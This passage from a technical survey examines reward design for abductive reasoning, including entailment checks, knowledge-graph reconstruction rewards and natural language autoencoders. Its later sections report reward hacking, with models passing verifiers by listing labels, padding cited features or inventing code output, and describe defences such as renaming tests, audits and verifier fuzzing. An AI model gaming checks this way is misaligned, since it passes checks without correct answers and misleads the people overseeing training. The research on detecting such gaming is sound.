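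*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how much accuracy is enough, though it used judge models that graded answers against a list of criteria. With a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The two rose together when the judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time. Today's entailment checkers look closer to the weaker judge, although agreement and balanced accuracy are different measures.

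Some of the checkers' apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. MiniCheck, the checker in Pham and colleagues' experiment, still lagged well behind larger models on claims that require several steps of reasoning, and deriving an observation from a hypothesis often takes several steps.

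A fifth of the ambiguous examples depended on knowledge outside the document. In one, the claim was supported only for a reader who knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. In everyday abduction, almost every item relies on unstated knowledge. The penny explains Brad's whistling only if we assume that people make wishes at fountains and that a wish can lift someone's mood, so two good checkers with different background knowledge may disagree.

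### Is entailment too strong a requirement?

Many causes only make their effects more probable, and a strict entailment check rejects every hypothesis that cites such a cause. Even with perfect background knowledge, for example, a wish doesn't guarantee that anyone will whistle. Philosophers raised this objection against Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is, in the standard case, to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Michael Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a disorder that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so syphilis doesn't entail paresis or even make it likely, yet doctors explain paresis by citing syphilis.

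One reply is to weaken the rules, so that "rain wets the lawn" becomes "rain normally wets the lawn". The conclusion then stands unless the theory contains an exception, such as a tarpaulin over the grass. DeFAb's theories use rules of this kind. This helps when a cause usually produces the observed effect, but not in the syphilis example, where it usually doesn't.

Another reply is to ask only that the hypothesis make the observation more probable than it was before:

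$$P(O \mid T, H) > P(O \mid T)$$

Syphilis passes the test easily, because the probability of paresis without it is zero. But the designer needs probabilities, and an inference classifier doesn't supply them. Roit and colleagues used as a reward the classifier's confidence that one text follows from another. A good classifier should give a low score to the claim that paresis follows from syphilis. A solver can't supply the probabilities either unless someone has put them into the theory. Formal puzzles such as ProofWriter avoid this problem because their rules have no exceptions.

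### Is it too weak?

Suppose we want to explain why a flagpole is 10 metres tall. The theory contains the geometry of light and the fact that the sun stands at 45 degrees. Given this theory, the hypothesis "the shadow is 10 metres long" entails that the pole is 10 metres tall. The hypothesis is also consistent with the theory and contains nothing superfluous, but it doesn't explain the height, because the height is what causes the shadow to be that long. This example, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, shows that entailment can run from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect.

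Changing the test to probability doesn't help. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable without explaining it.

For the wet lawn, the permitted list solves the problem. If the theory also included the rule that puddles on the grass mean a wet lawn, "there are puddles" would entail the observation, but the designer can leave puddles off the list and allow only causes. This works whenever someone who understands the subject writes the list. But van Fraassen thought that even the direction of explanation depends on the context. If someone chose the height of a tower so that its shadow would fall on a particular spot, the intended shadow explains the height.

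The objection is weak for AbductionRules, which uses rules such as "smart, kind and quiet things are round". Being smart doesn't cause a thing to be round, and the task is only to find the fact that makes the conclusion follow.

In free text there is no list, so a judge has to decide whether the hypothesis describes a cause. The judge could check whether changing only the supposed cause would change the observation. Turning off the sprinkler could keep the lawn dry, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not make the pole taller. The directionality score in CEDAR-GRPO rates only whether the reasoning moves from evidence to explanation, so a model that reasoned from the pole's height to the shadow could get full marks even though the shadow doesn't cause the height.

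## Can a reward check that the hypothesis reconstructs the observation?

A program can grade an answer to the block puzzle by working out how the proposed structure looks from above and comparing that view with the one in the prompt. All 81 valid structures give the right view, so all 81 earn the reward. A reconstruction check like this one works out what we would observe if the hypothesis were true, then compares that with what we did observe.

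An entailment check also goes from the hypothesis to the observation, but its result is only yes or no. A reconstruction check can give partial credit to a structure that fills three of the four squares. It can also penalise a hypothesis for predicting too much. If the prompt lists only the filled squares, a structure that covers the whole grid entails all of them, but its view from above looks quite different from the observed one.

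### Training on a knowledge graph

In *Advancing Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs through Complex Logical Hypothesis Generation*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a training reward for abduction that checks whether the hypothesis reconstructs the observation. They worked with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a song and the singer who recorded it. The observation is a set of entities, and the hypothesis is a logical query that should pick them out. In one of their examples, a user of a social network follows five celebrities, and the hypothesis is that all five are actors and screenwriters born in Los Angeles. Running this query returns everyone in the graph who fits that description.

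The method, RLF-KG (reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback), starts by generating its own data. A program samples a query from the graph, using one of 13 templates that range from a single link to combinations with AND, OR and NOT. It runs the query, then stores the entities it finds, at most 32, as the observation and the query as the reference hypothesis. FB15k-237, a graph with 14,505 entities, yielded about 6.4 million observation-hypothesis pairs.

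A small transformer then learns, through supervised training, to write the reference query from the observation. The model therefore learns to imitate the reference even when a different query would return the same entities.

The last step is reinforcement learning with PPO. The model writes a query $H$ for an observation $O$, and a search program finds the set $[H]_G$ of all entities in the training graph $G$ that satisfy the query. The reward is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entities in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

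$$R = \frac{|[H]_G \cap O|}{|[H]_G \cup O|}$$

The reward is 1 if the model's query returns exactly the observed entities and 0 if it returns none of them. It does not depend on the reference query. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its supervised version.

For the final test, Bai and colleagues ran the model's queries on a larger graph that included links they had held back during training. Each test observation contains at least one entity that the reference query finds only by using those links. A model therefore can't rely on queries that fit only the training graph.

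### A better fit with less resemblance to the reference

Bai and colleagues also measured how closely each query resembled the reference, using Smatch, a score that compares two queries as diagrams of nodes and labelled links. The table shows the results for their encoder-decoder model, with overlap measured by the Jaccard index.

| Graph | Training | Overlap with the observation | Similarity to the reference |
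|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | Supervised only | 0.565 | 0.602 |
| | Overlap reward | 0.666 | 0.530 |
| | Overlap and similarity reward | 0.660 | 0.568 |
| WN18RR | Supervised only | 0.708 | 0.558 |
| | Overlap reward | 0.753 | 0.540 |
| | Overlap and similarity reward | 0.757 | 0.545 |
| DBpedia50 | Supervised only | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| | Overlap reward | 0.731 | 0.541 |
| | Overlap and similarity reward | 0.696 | 0.532 |

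On FB15k-237, the overlap reward made the model's queries account for the observations better (average overlap rose from 0.565 to 0.666), while their similarity to the reference fell from 0.602 to 0.530. A reward for matching the reference would have worked against at least part of this improvement.

In one of the paper's examples, the observation is a set of seven musical works. The reference query selects works that have a follow-up in the jazz genre, except "Here 'Tis". The supervised model wrote almost the same query but excluded "Lee Morgan Sextet" instead. Its query missed that observed work and returned "Here 'Tis", for an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75. After reinforcement learning, the model left out the exclusion. That query returned all seven works plus "Here 'Tis", for an overlap of 7/8, or 0.875, but its similarity to the reference was only 0.400, compared with 0.909 for the supervised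 model's query.

In another example, the observation is a set of 28 companies, and the reference describes them as sharing an industry with Yahoo! but not with IBM. The trained model wrote Oracle instead of IBM. Its query returns the same 28 companies, so it earns the full overlap reward, but an exact-match reward would give it 0.

DBpedia50 is an exception, where both scores rose. It is the smallest of the three datasets, and the supervised model's queries resembled the references least on this graph, so the model may have had more to learn. The exception also depends on the architecture, since overlap rose and similarity fell on all three graphs when Bai and colleagues trained a decoder-only model with the same reward.

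The averages also don't show differences between kinds of query. On FB15k-237, the encoder-decoder's similarity score rose from 0.342 to 0.721 when the reference was a single link. The score fell from 0.570 to 0.364 for one of the more complex templates, in which two conditions identify an intermediate entity and a further link leads to the answer. Overlap rose in both cases. The similarity scores may have moved in opposite directions because the trained model generated simpler queries, which are closer to simple references than to complex ones.

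Bai and colleagues compared their model with a brute-force search that tries all single-link queries and keeps the one with the highest overlap on the training graph. On FB15k-237, this search reached an overlap of 0.635, well above the supervised model, but its similarity to the reference was only 0.305. Many observations must therefore have a short explanation that fits quite well but differs greatly from the reference. The search took 16,345 minutes, though, compared with 264 for the trained model.

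Once the reward measured overlap, also rewarding similarity to the reference helped little. On FB15k-237 and WN18RR, it restored some of the lost resemblance to the reference but hardly changed the overlap. On DBpedia50, it lowered both scores. Bai and colleagues suspect that the extra term makes the model overfit the training references.

### Three ways to measure overlap

In these experiments, each observation is the complete answer to some query, so an entity's absence from the set is informative. Real observations are often incomplete. In the example of the five celebrities, the user probably doesn't follow every actor and screenwriter born in Los Angeles, and an explanation of his taste shouldn't have to predict that he does.

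Whether the reward allows for this depends on the measure. The Dice coefficient and the overlap coefficient have the same numerator as the Jaccard index, apart from a factor of 2, but different denominators:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|[H]_G \cap O|}{|[H]_G| + |O|} \qquad \text{Overlap coefficient} = \frac{|[H]_G \cap O|}{\min(|[H]_G|,\,|O|)}$$

Suppose an observation contains five entities and a query returns eight, including four of the five. The two sets contain nine distinct entities in total, so the Jaccard index is 4/9. The Dice coefficient is 8/13, and the overlap coefficient is 4/5. The table gives other cases.

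| Entities the query returns | Observed entities among them | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Dice never changes the ranking of two queries for the same observation, because it depends only on the Jaccard index $J$:

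$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

It is more lenient, however. Close to a perfect match, a small mistake costs about half as much under Dice as under Jaccard.

The overlap coefficient can change the ranking because it gives the maximum score whenever one set contains the other. A query that returns 500 entities, including all five observed ones, scores the same as a perfect query, and so does a query that returns only one of the five.

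A Jaccard index of 0.01 is fair for a query that returns 500 people if the five people are all the winners of some prize, because the query doesn't explain why these five won. The same score is far too low if they are five people a user happens to follow. A designer can't simply switch to the overlap coefficient, though, because it would give a perfect score to the hypothesis that all five are human beings.

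### A smoother reward

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2025) combined all three measures in *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*. They report that an average observation in DBpedia50 has about 50 reasonable hypotheses. Their system, CtrlHGen, lets the user choose among kinds of hypothesis by naming an entity or relation that the query must mention, setting the number of entities or relations, or prescribing a template. In one demonstration, the observation is four country songs. The system first described them as songs by an artist associated with Ken Mellons, then as songs by Tracy Lawrence when the user wanted simple logic. Both queries return exactly the four songs.

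The researchers consider the Jaccard index oversensitive. One wrong entity or relation in a long query can change most of the results, so a nearly correct query can get a very low reward. They therefore added Dice and the overlap coefficient, each with half the weight of Jaccard. The query in the table that returns eight entities would get about 1.15 out of a possible 2, and the one that returns 500 would get 0.52. A separate term is 1 if the query meets the user's condition, and the total reward is the average of the two terms. Training uses GRPO with groups of four queries.

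They tested the change on WN18RR, with the user prescribing the template. Supervised training alone gave an average Jaccard index of 0.715. Reinforcement learning raised this strict measure to 0.748 without the two softer measures in the reward, and to 0.770 with them. With them, the model also followed the prescribed template more often, 93.5% of the time compared with 90.3%. But the softer measures doubled the highest possible reward for fit, so doubling the weight of the Jaccard reward might have achieved some of the same gain.

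Without the condition term, the Jaccard index was slightly higher, at 0.775, but the model followed the template only 68.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues also compared individual templates and found that those with negation mostly fitted the observation better without the term, while those that only combined conditions with AND fitted better with it.

### Checking drafts along the way

RLF-KG and CtrlHGen run a query only after the model has finished writing it. *Unifying Deductive and Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs with Masked Diffusion Model* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARK, which does part of this check while writing the query. DARK is a masked diffusion model, which starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. The sequence contains both a query and the entities that query returns. DARK performs abduction when the query is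 blank, and predicts what the query would return when the entities are blank.

While it writes a hypothesis, DARK regularly stops to draft four complete queries. It predicts each query's result and continues from the draft whose predicted result overlaps most with the observation. The model makes these predictions without searching the graph, and they are often wrong. In a separate test of question answering, its top answer was correct for 36.5% to 42.3% of queries, depending on the graph. More frequent checks still generally led to better hypotheses, so even unreliable predictions can help to choose between drafts.

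A program does search the graph to compute the training reward. In one part of the training, the model completes both a query and its results, and the reward is the overlap between the results it wrote and the ones the graph returns. A model given nothing to start from can earn this reward by repeatedly writing the same safe query and results, so the researchers left part of a real example visible and mixed in ordinary reasoning tasks.

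The table compares average Jaccard scores from the three papers. The range for CtrlHGen covers its five kinds of user condition.

| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLF-KG, decoder-only | 0.660 | 0.726 | 0.643 |
| RLF-KG, encoder-decoder | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.731 |
| CtrlHGen | 0.631–0.655 | 0.730–0.770 | 0.721–0.752 |
| DARK | 0.672 | 0.736 | 0.725 |

The DARK paper reports a gain over RLF-KG on all three graphs, but its scores for RLF-KG match those of the weaker, decoder-only version. DARK beats the encoder-decoder version only on FB15k-237. CtrlHGen's user conditions come from the reference query, which gives the model a hint that the other methods lack, but it still scored lower on FB15k-237 than either version of RLF-KG. The papers may have sampled different test queries, so small differences mean little. The evidence that an overlap reward improves on supervised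 training is much stronger than the evidence that the later refinements improve on the original reward.

### Running a program

The check is simpler for programs, because an interpreter can run them exactly. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method in which a language model generates its own coding problems and learns from solving them, includes an abduction task. The model receives a program and its output and has to infer an input. The grader runs the program on the model's answer, and any input that yields the output earns the reward.

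For example, suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and the output is 2, 5, 9. The original input may have been 9, 2, 5, but all six possible orders of these numbers give the same output. An exact-match reward would accept only the original order, while the reconstruction check accepts all six without anyone having to list them in advance.

Here the program is the background knowledge and the input is the hypothesis. In GEAR's tasks, the inputs are given and the model proposes a program as the hypothesis, but the grader still runs the program and compares outputs. In both cases, checking a hypothesis is often much easier than finding one. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from their product can be practically impossible.

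A yes-or-no comparison of outputs brings back the problem of groups in which every answer gets 0. Partial credit would help only if almost-correct outputs tend to come from almost-correct inputs, as they do with a sorting program. If the program scrambles its input, changing one digit can alter the whole output, and the model would learn nothing useful from a similarity score.

### Explaining a neuron by predicting it

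Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have used the same idea to score plain-language explanations. The observation is a record of how strongly some part of the network responds to different texts, and the hypothesis is a sentence about what that part responds to. There is no reference answer, because nobody knows in advance what the part does.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read the passages that a neuron responded to most strongly and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, using only that explanation, predicted the neuron's response to each token of some text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real responses. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, the project covered all 307,200 neurons, but GPT-4's explanations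 were worse than those written by people. The researchers could raise the scores by having GPT-4 come up with counterexamples and revise its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them.

A high score did not guarantee a precise explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations for the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment. As predictions of when the neurons would respond, these explanations had a precision of 0.64, meaning that about a third of the predicted responses did not occur.

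### Turning activations into text

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic turned this kind of score into a training reward. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads each token. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the rebuilt version, the verbalizer's reward is essentially

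$$R = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

so a description earns more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always outputs the average activation.

In a knowledge graph, the search program stays the same during training. Here the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so the two could develop a code that no human can read. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on Claude's summaries of text, which gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. Reinforcement learning raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their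 ordinary meaning.

The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, its activations represented the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began. The researchers therefore checked the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

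But the descriptions also contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. Deleting a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for the reconstructor to reliably check individual statements.

The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters replaced Claude's summaries with deliberately false ones before reinforcement learning. A judge model found 99.3% of the finished system's claims implausible, yet the system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a system with normal summaries. Even in the normal system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while the reconstruction improved.

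The experimenters suggest that a few true details may have carried most of the information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to get everything wrong. A system given only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also have followed a pattern, in which case the reconstructor could have learned what each kind of falsehood stood for.

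Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the criterion. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it is true or that it describes the activation's role in the model. The same problem arises with knowledge graphs. One CtrlHGen query identifies 14 organisations, including Intel, Walmart and the Seattle Mariners, as those that employ people who worked on the crew of the film *Smokin' Aces*. It returns exactly the right 14 and earns the full reward for fit, but few people would call it an explanation.

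Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change something inside the model and observe its behaviour. In their main example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The intervention succeeded about half the time. Such tests could supplement a reconstruction reward, but each claim would need its own experiment.

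In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked whether better reconstruction made the descriptions more useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks such as working out when a book was written or which technique the model was using on a mathematics problem. Scores on all the tasks improved greatly in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400 steps, scores on the book and mathematics tasks fell while the reconstruction reward continued to rise. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions have limited room, and that details that helped rebuild the numbers replaced details useful to a human auditor.

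They then added a judge model that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using it for only the last 50 steps made the claims considerably more accurate. The one clear drawback was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the model's activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

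### What the check needs

Every reconstruction check needs a runnable forward model, which is a procedure that takes a hypothesis and produces the observation we should expect. The block puzzle uses a few lines of geometry, RLF-KG a graph search, and Absolute Zero a code interpreter. The autoencoders needed a trained forward model, which took far more computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning alone took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half.

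No such procedure exists for the story about Brad and the fountain. A designer could ask a language model what Brad would probably do after making a wish and compare its answer with the whistling. But a happy person might do many things next, and most predictions would not mention whistling even if the explanation were right. It might work better to use the weaker version of the entailment test and check whether a wish makes whistling more probable.

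Chance causes the same difficulty in medicine. Most simulated patients with untreated syphilis will not develop paresis, so a designer would have to run the simulation many times and base the reward on the share of runs that produce it. This share will be small, but larger than for any other disease.

A forward model can also be wrong. When Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on FB15k-237, Grok-3 described a group of singers that included Justin Bieber and Kendrick Lamar as people who had made hip-hop music. The graph doesn't list Bieber as a hip-hop singer, so the query did not return him and scored lower. The reward can only measure agreement with the graph, not whether Bieber has made hip-hop music, so a model trained on it will learn the graph's mistakes and omissions along with its facts.

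Finally, the forward model should run only from causes to effects. An equation relating a flagpole's height to its shadow can be solved in either direction, so a check based on it would allow the shadow as an explanation of the height. A simulation that only computes the shadow from the height prevents this.

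## How do empty or trivial hypotheses pass these checks, and what stops them?

A reward that accepts every hypothesis that fits the observation also accepts some that explain nothing. "The lawn is wet because there is water on the grass" can pass an entailment check, and it may be easier for a model to generate than a real cause. Exact match rarely has this problem, because few annotators would choose such an answer as the reference. A designer who drops the reference answer needs other checks to reject empty hypotheses, and each of those checks can also reject a sound one.

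### Four kinds of empty hypothesis

A model can pass an entailment check that has no further conditions by restating the observation, because every statement entails itself. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave language models small invented worlds and asked for hypotheses that would explain a list of observations. Some answers repeated the observations, which Sun and Saparov count as technically valid but poor, because a repeated observation explains only itself.

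A model can also list the data, like the lookup table in the digit-reversal example. That table fits every visible pair but predicts nothing else. A subtler version can arise when an agent learns an unfamiliar game by writing a program that simulates it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests such programs by replaying the recorded moves, and notes that a program can pass this test and still be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried.

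A contradiction such as "it rained and it did not rain" also passes, since it entails everything. If the facts given in the prompt contradict each other, they already entail the observation, so every answer earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from it.

Finally, a claim can be so broad that it fits any outcome. Suppose a company's software blocks an employee's request to send a file, and the model has to name the features of the request that led to the block. "Everything about the request" is always enough to determine the decision, so that answer would also pass if the software had allowed the request.

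A judge model may reward an answer that has no content. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge gave mathematics answers a reward of 0 or 1. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on lookup tables. In each task, the model is given descriptions of some trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the given trains and accepts it if it labels every train correctly.

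Instead of giving a rule, some models wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The checker accepted these lists, although the prompt asked for the pattern behind the labels. GPT-5 also produced a version that had the form of a rule but only named particular cars: a train is eastbound if it has this car, or that one, or another.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty and counted the answers that passed this way. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. More effort also helped it find real rules, raising its accuracy on the hardest quarter of the tasks from 8% to 44%. All models together produced 40 such answers in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest.

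Most of these came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, which produced 368, including 184 on the 250 hardest tasks. The full GPT-5 produced only four.

The eight models that the researchers class as trained without RLVR produced no such hypotheses, though this classification is an assumption for OpenAI's models. Two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also produced none. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had the same kind of training as one of those two but for longer, and it produced 13. RLVR therefore seems to encourage such hypotheses, but not every model trained with it produces them.

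To detect these answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and check each answer again. Train 0 might become t1 and its car c1, but colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still works because it names no particular train or car. The list fails because there is no longer a train 0. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing because the renamed task has the same logical structure.

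They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each. One was rewarded using the ordinary check and the other using the check with new names. In the first run, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Since the runs differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the ordinary check caused the behaviour, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

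Renaming catches only lists that use names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in enough detail that no other train in the prompt fits, and join the descriptions with "or". This rule would pass under any names, but it is still a lookup table and would probably fail on new trains.

The train task is also inductive, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to abduction. Renaming often can't be applied directly there, because many abductive hypotheses are about an individual. In one of Sun and Saparov's tasks, the given facts are that cats have certain properties and that Amy has them too, and the right answer is "Amy is a cat". If the checker renames Amy in the facts but not in the answer, this sound hypothesis fails. Renaming her in the answer as well would fix that, but the same change would let the list of trains pass. Renaming is useful when the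 hypothesis should be a general rule, as in Batzoglou's puzzles about exceptions, but not when it is a missing fact about an individual.

### Citing everything

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations like the one for the blocked file. Their artificial policies allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

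One of their rewards checks whether the cited features are sufficient, meaning that every request with the same values for those features would get the same decision. This is close to an entailment check with no minimality requirement, with the policy as the background, the decision as the observation and the cited features as the hypothesis. The researchers also computed a true score, which penalizes irrelevant features, but didn't use it in this run.

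After 150 training steps, the sufficiency score on new policies was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One answer from late in training cited eight features when three had determined the decision. Answers had become slightly shorter on average, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the true score instead, it rose to an average of 0.871.

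A reward for citing the relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones, failed in the same way. The reward reached 0.974, while the true score ended at 0.692. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term, which measures the share of cited features that are relevant.

They repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software, models and settings. In all ten repetitions, the model ended with a lower true score than one trained on the true score, but the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original setup. They tested several explanations for the smaller gap, and none accounted for it.

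### When a higher reward means fewer correct answers

A model can earn more reward while giving fewer correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens, assuming that the check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Write $p$ for the share of all answers that the check accepts and $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then $p(1-q)$. If a dot marks the rate of change during training, correctness falls whenever

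$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the loss from accepted answers getting worse, and the right side is the gain from the check accepting more answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 60%. The reward rises by 30 percentage points, but accepted correct answers fall from 40% to 32% of all answers.

The wrong share can grow even though correct and wrong answers earn the same reward. Imagine that a model has only three possible explanations for the wet lawn: "it rained", "there is water on the grass" and "the hose lay on the lawn". The check accepts the first two. Let $p_G$ be the probability of the rain answer and $p_H$ that of the water answer, and suppose training can adjust the score of each answer separately. Moya and colleagues show that

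$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H-p_G)$$

so whichever accepted answer is more common pulls further ahead. If the model starts by writing the water answer 30% of the time and the rain answer 20% of the time, training favours the empty one.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that makes sound answers more likely can also make empty ones more or less likely. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, the outcome still depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout the recorded period when it was 50%.

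The damage also depends on what the model has to do to trigger a false acceptance. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues gave full reward to any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the sums properly. When it was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The initial rate of false acceptance did not predict which errors would lead to collapse.

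An abductive reward may behave similarly. An unnecessary assumption can accompany a good explanation, as "Certainly" accompanied a correct sum. But a restatement replaces the explanation, so it could do more harm even if the model rarely writes one at first.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Monitoring the rewards and training logs alone, however closely, won't reveal whether the check accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues imagine two training runs with the same prompts, random choices and check. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The check gives the same rewards in both, so the updates and logs are identical too.

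The proof no longer applies if the designer knows more about the task, for example that a restatement never counts as an explanation. Audits, in which someone examines an accepted answer and records whether it is correct, also provide such knowledge.

Moya and colleagues use the audits to adjust each training update. Let $g$ be the direction that most increases acceptance, and $a$ the direction that most increases the probability of the wrong answers found by auditing. Their correction adds

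$$u = -\lambda\left(a - \frac{g^\top a}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The term $-\lambda a$ makes the audited errors less likely. The rest removes any part of this change that would affect how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Since the correction leaves total acceptance alone, whatever probability it takes from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones.

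The researchers tested the correction on a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. With ordinary GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

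These results are impressive, but the task had one obvious trick and the audits were always right. People auditing everyday explanations will sometimes disagree about whether an answer explains anything. The theory's guarantee also holds only if the audits cover every wrong answer the check accepts and the check never rejects a correct one. If it does reject some sound hypotheses, training may make those rarer faster than it makes the accepted ones more common.

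Using a correct grader occasionally is not always enough either. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that doing this every ten steps overcame the plateaus, but preventing collapse required doing it every two steps.

### Testing the check before training

A designer can also look for false acceptances before training starts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, borrows fuzzing from software testing, where it means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray generated wrong answers of known types, ran each through a lenient checker and a stricter one, and examined the answers that only the lenient one accepted.

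Deliberately faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search that used only the rewards took at most two attempts to find a wrong mathematics answer that earned a reward.

Ray also tested existing checkers on 60 wrong mathematics answers and 40 correct ones. Math-verify accepted all the correct answers and 10 wrong ones, which contained the right number but not as a properly marked final answer. A stricter checker made no mistakes on this set, but it couldn't parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in other formats.

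A third checker, for tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The test contained no correct calls, so a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. A test set for an abductive reward should therefore contain sound hypotheses, including unusual ones such as the burst paddling pool, as well as restatements, lists, contradictions and claims that cover everything.

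Ray's tasks are synthetic, and the study trained no language models. Arunkumar and colleagues connected a test of this kind to training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The error rate was 0.208 for the sufficiency check and 0.504, about chance, for a check based only on whether the model named the right decision.

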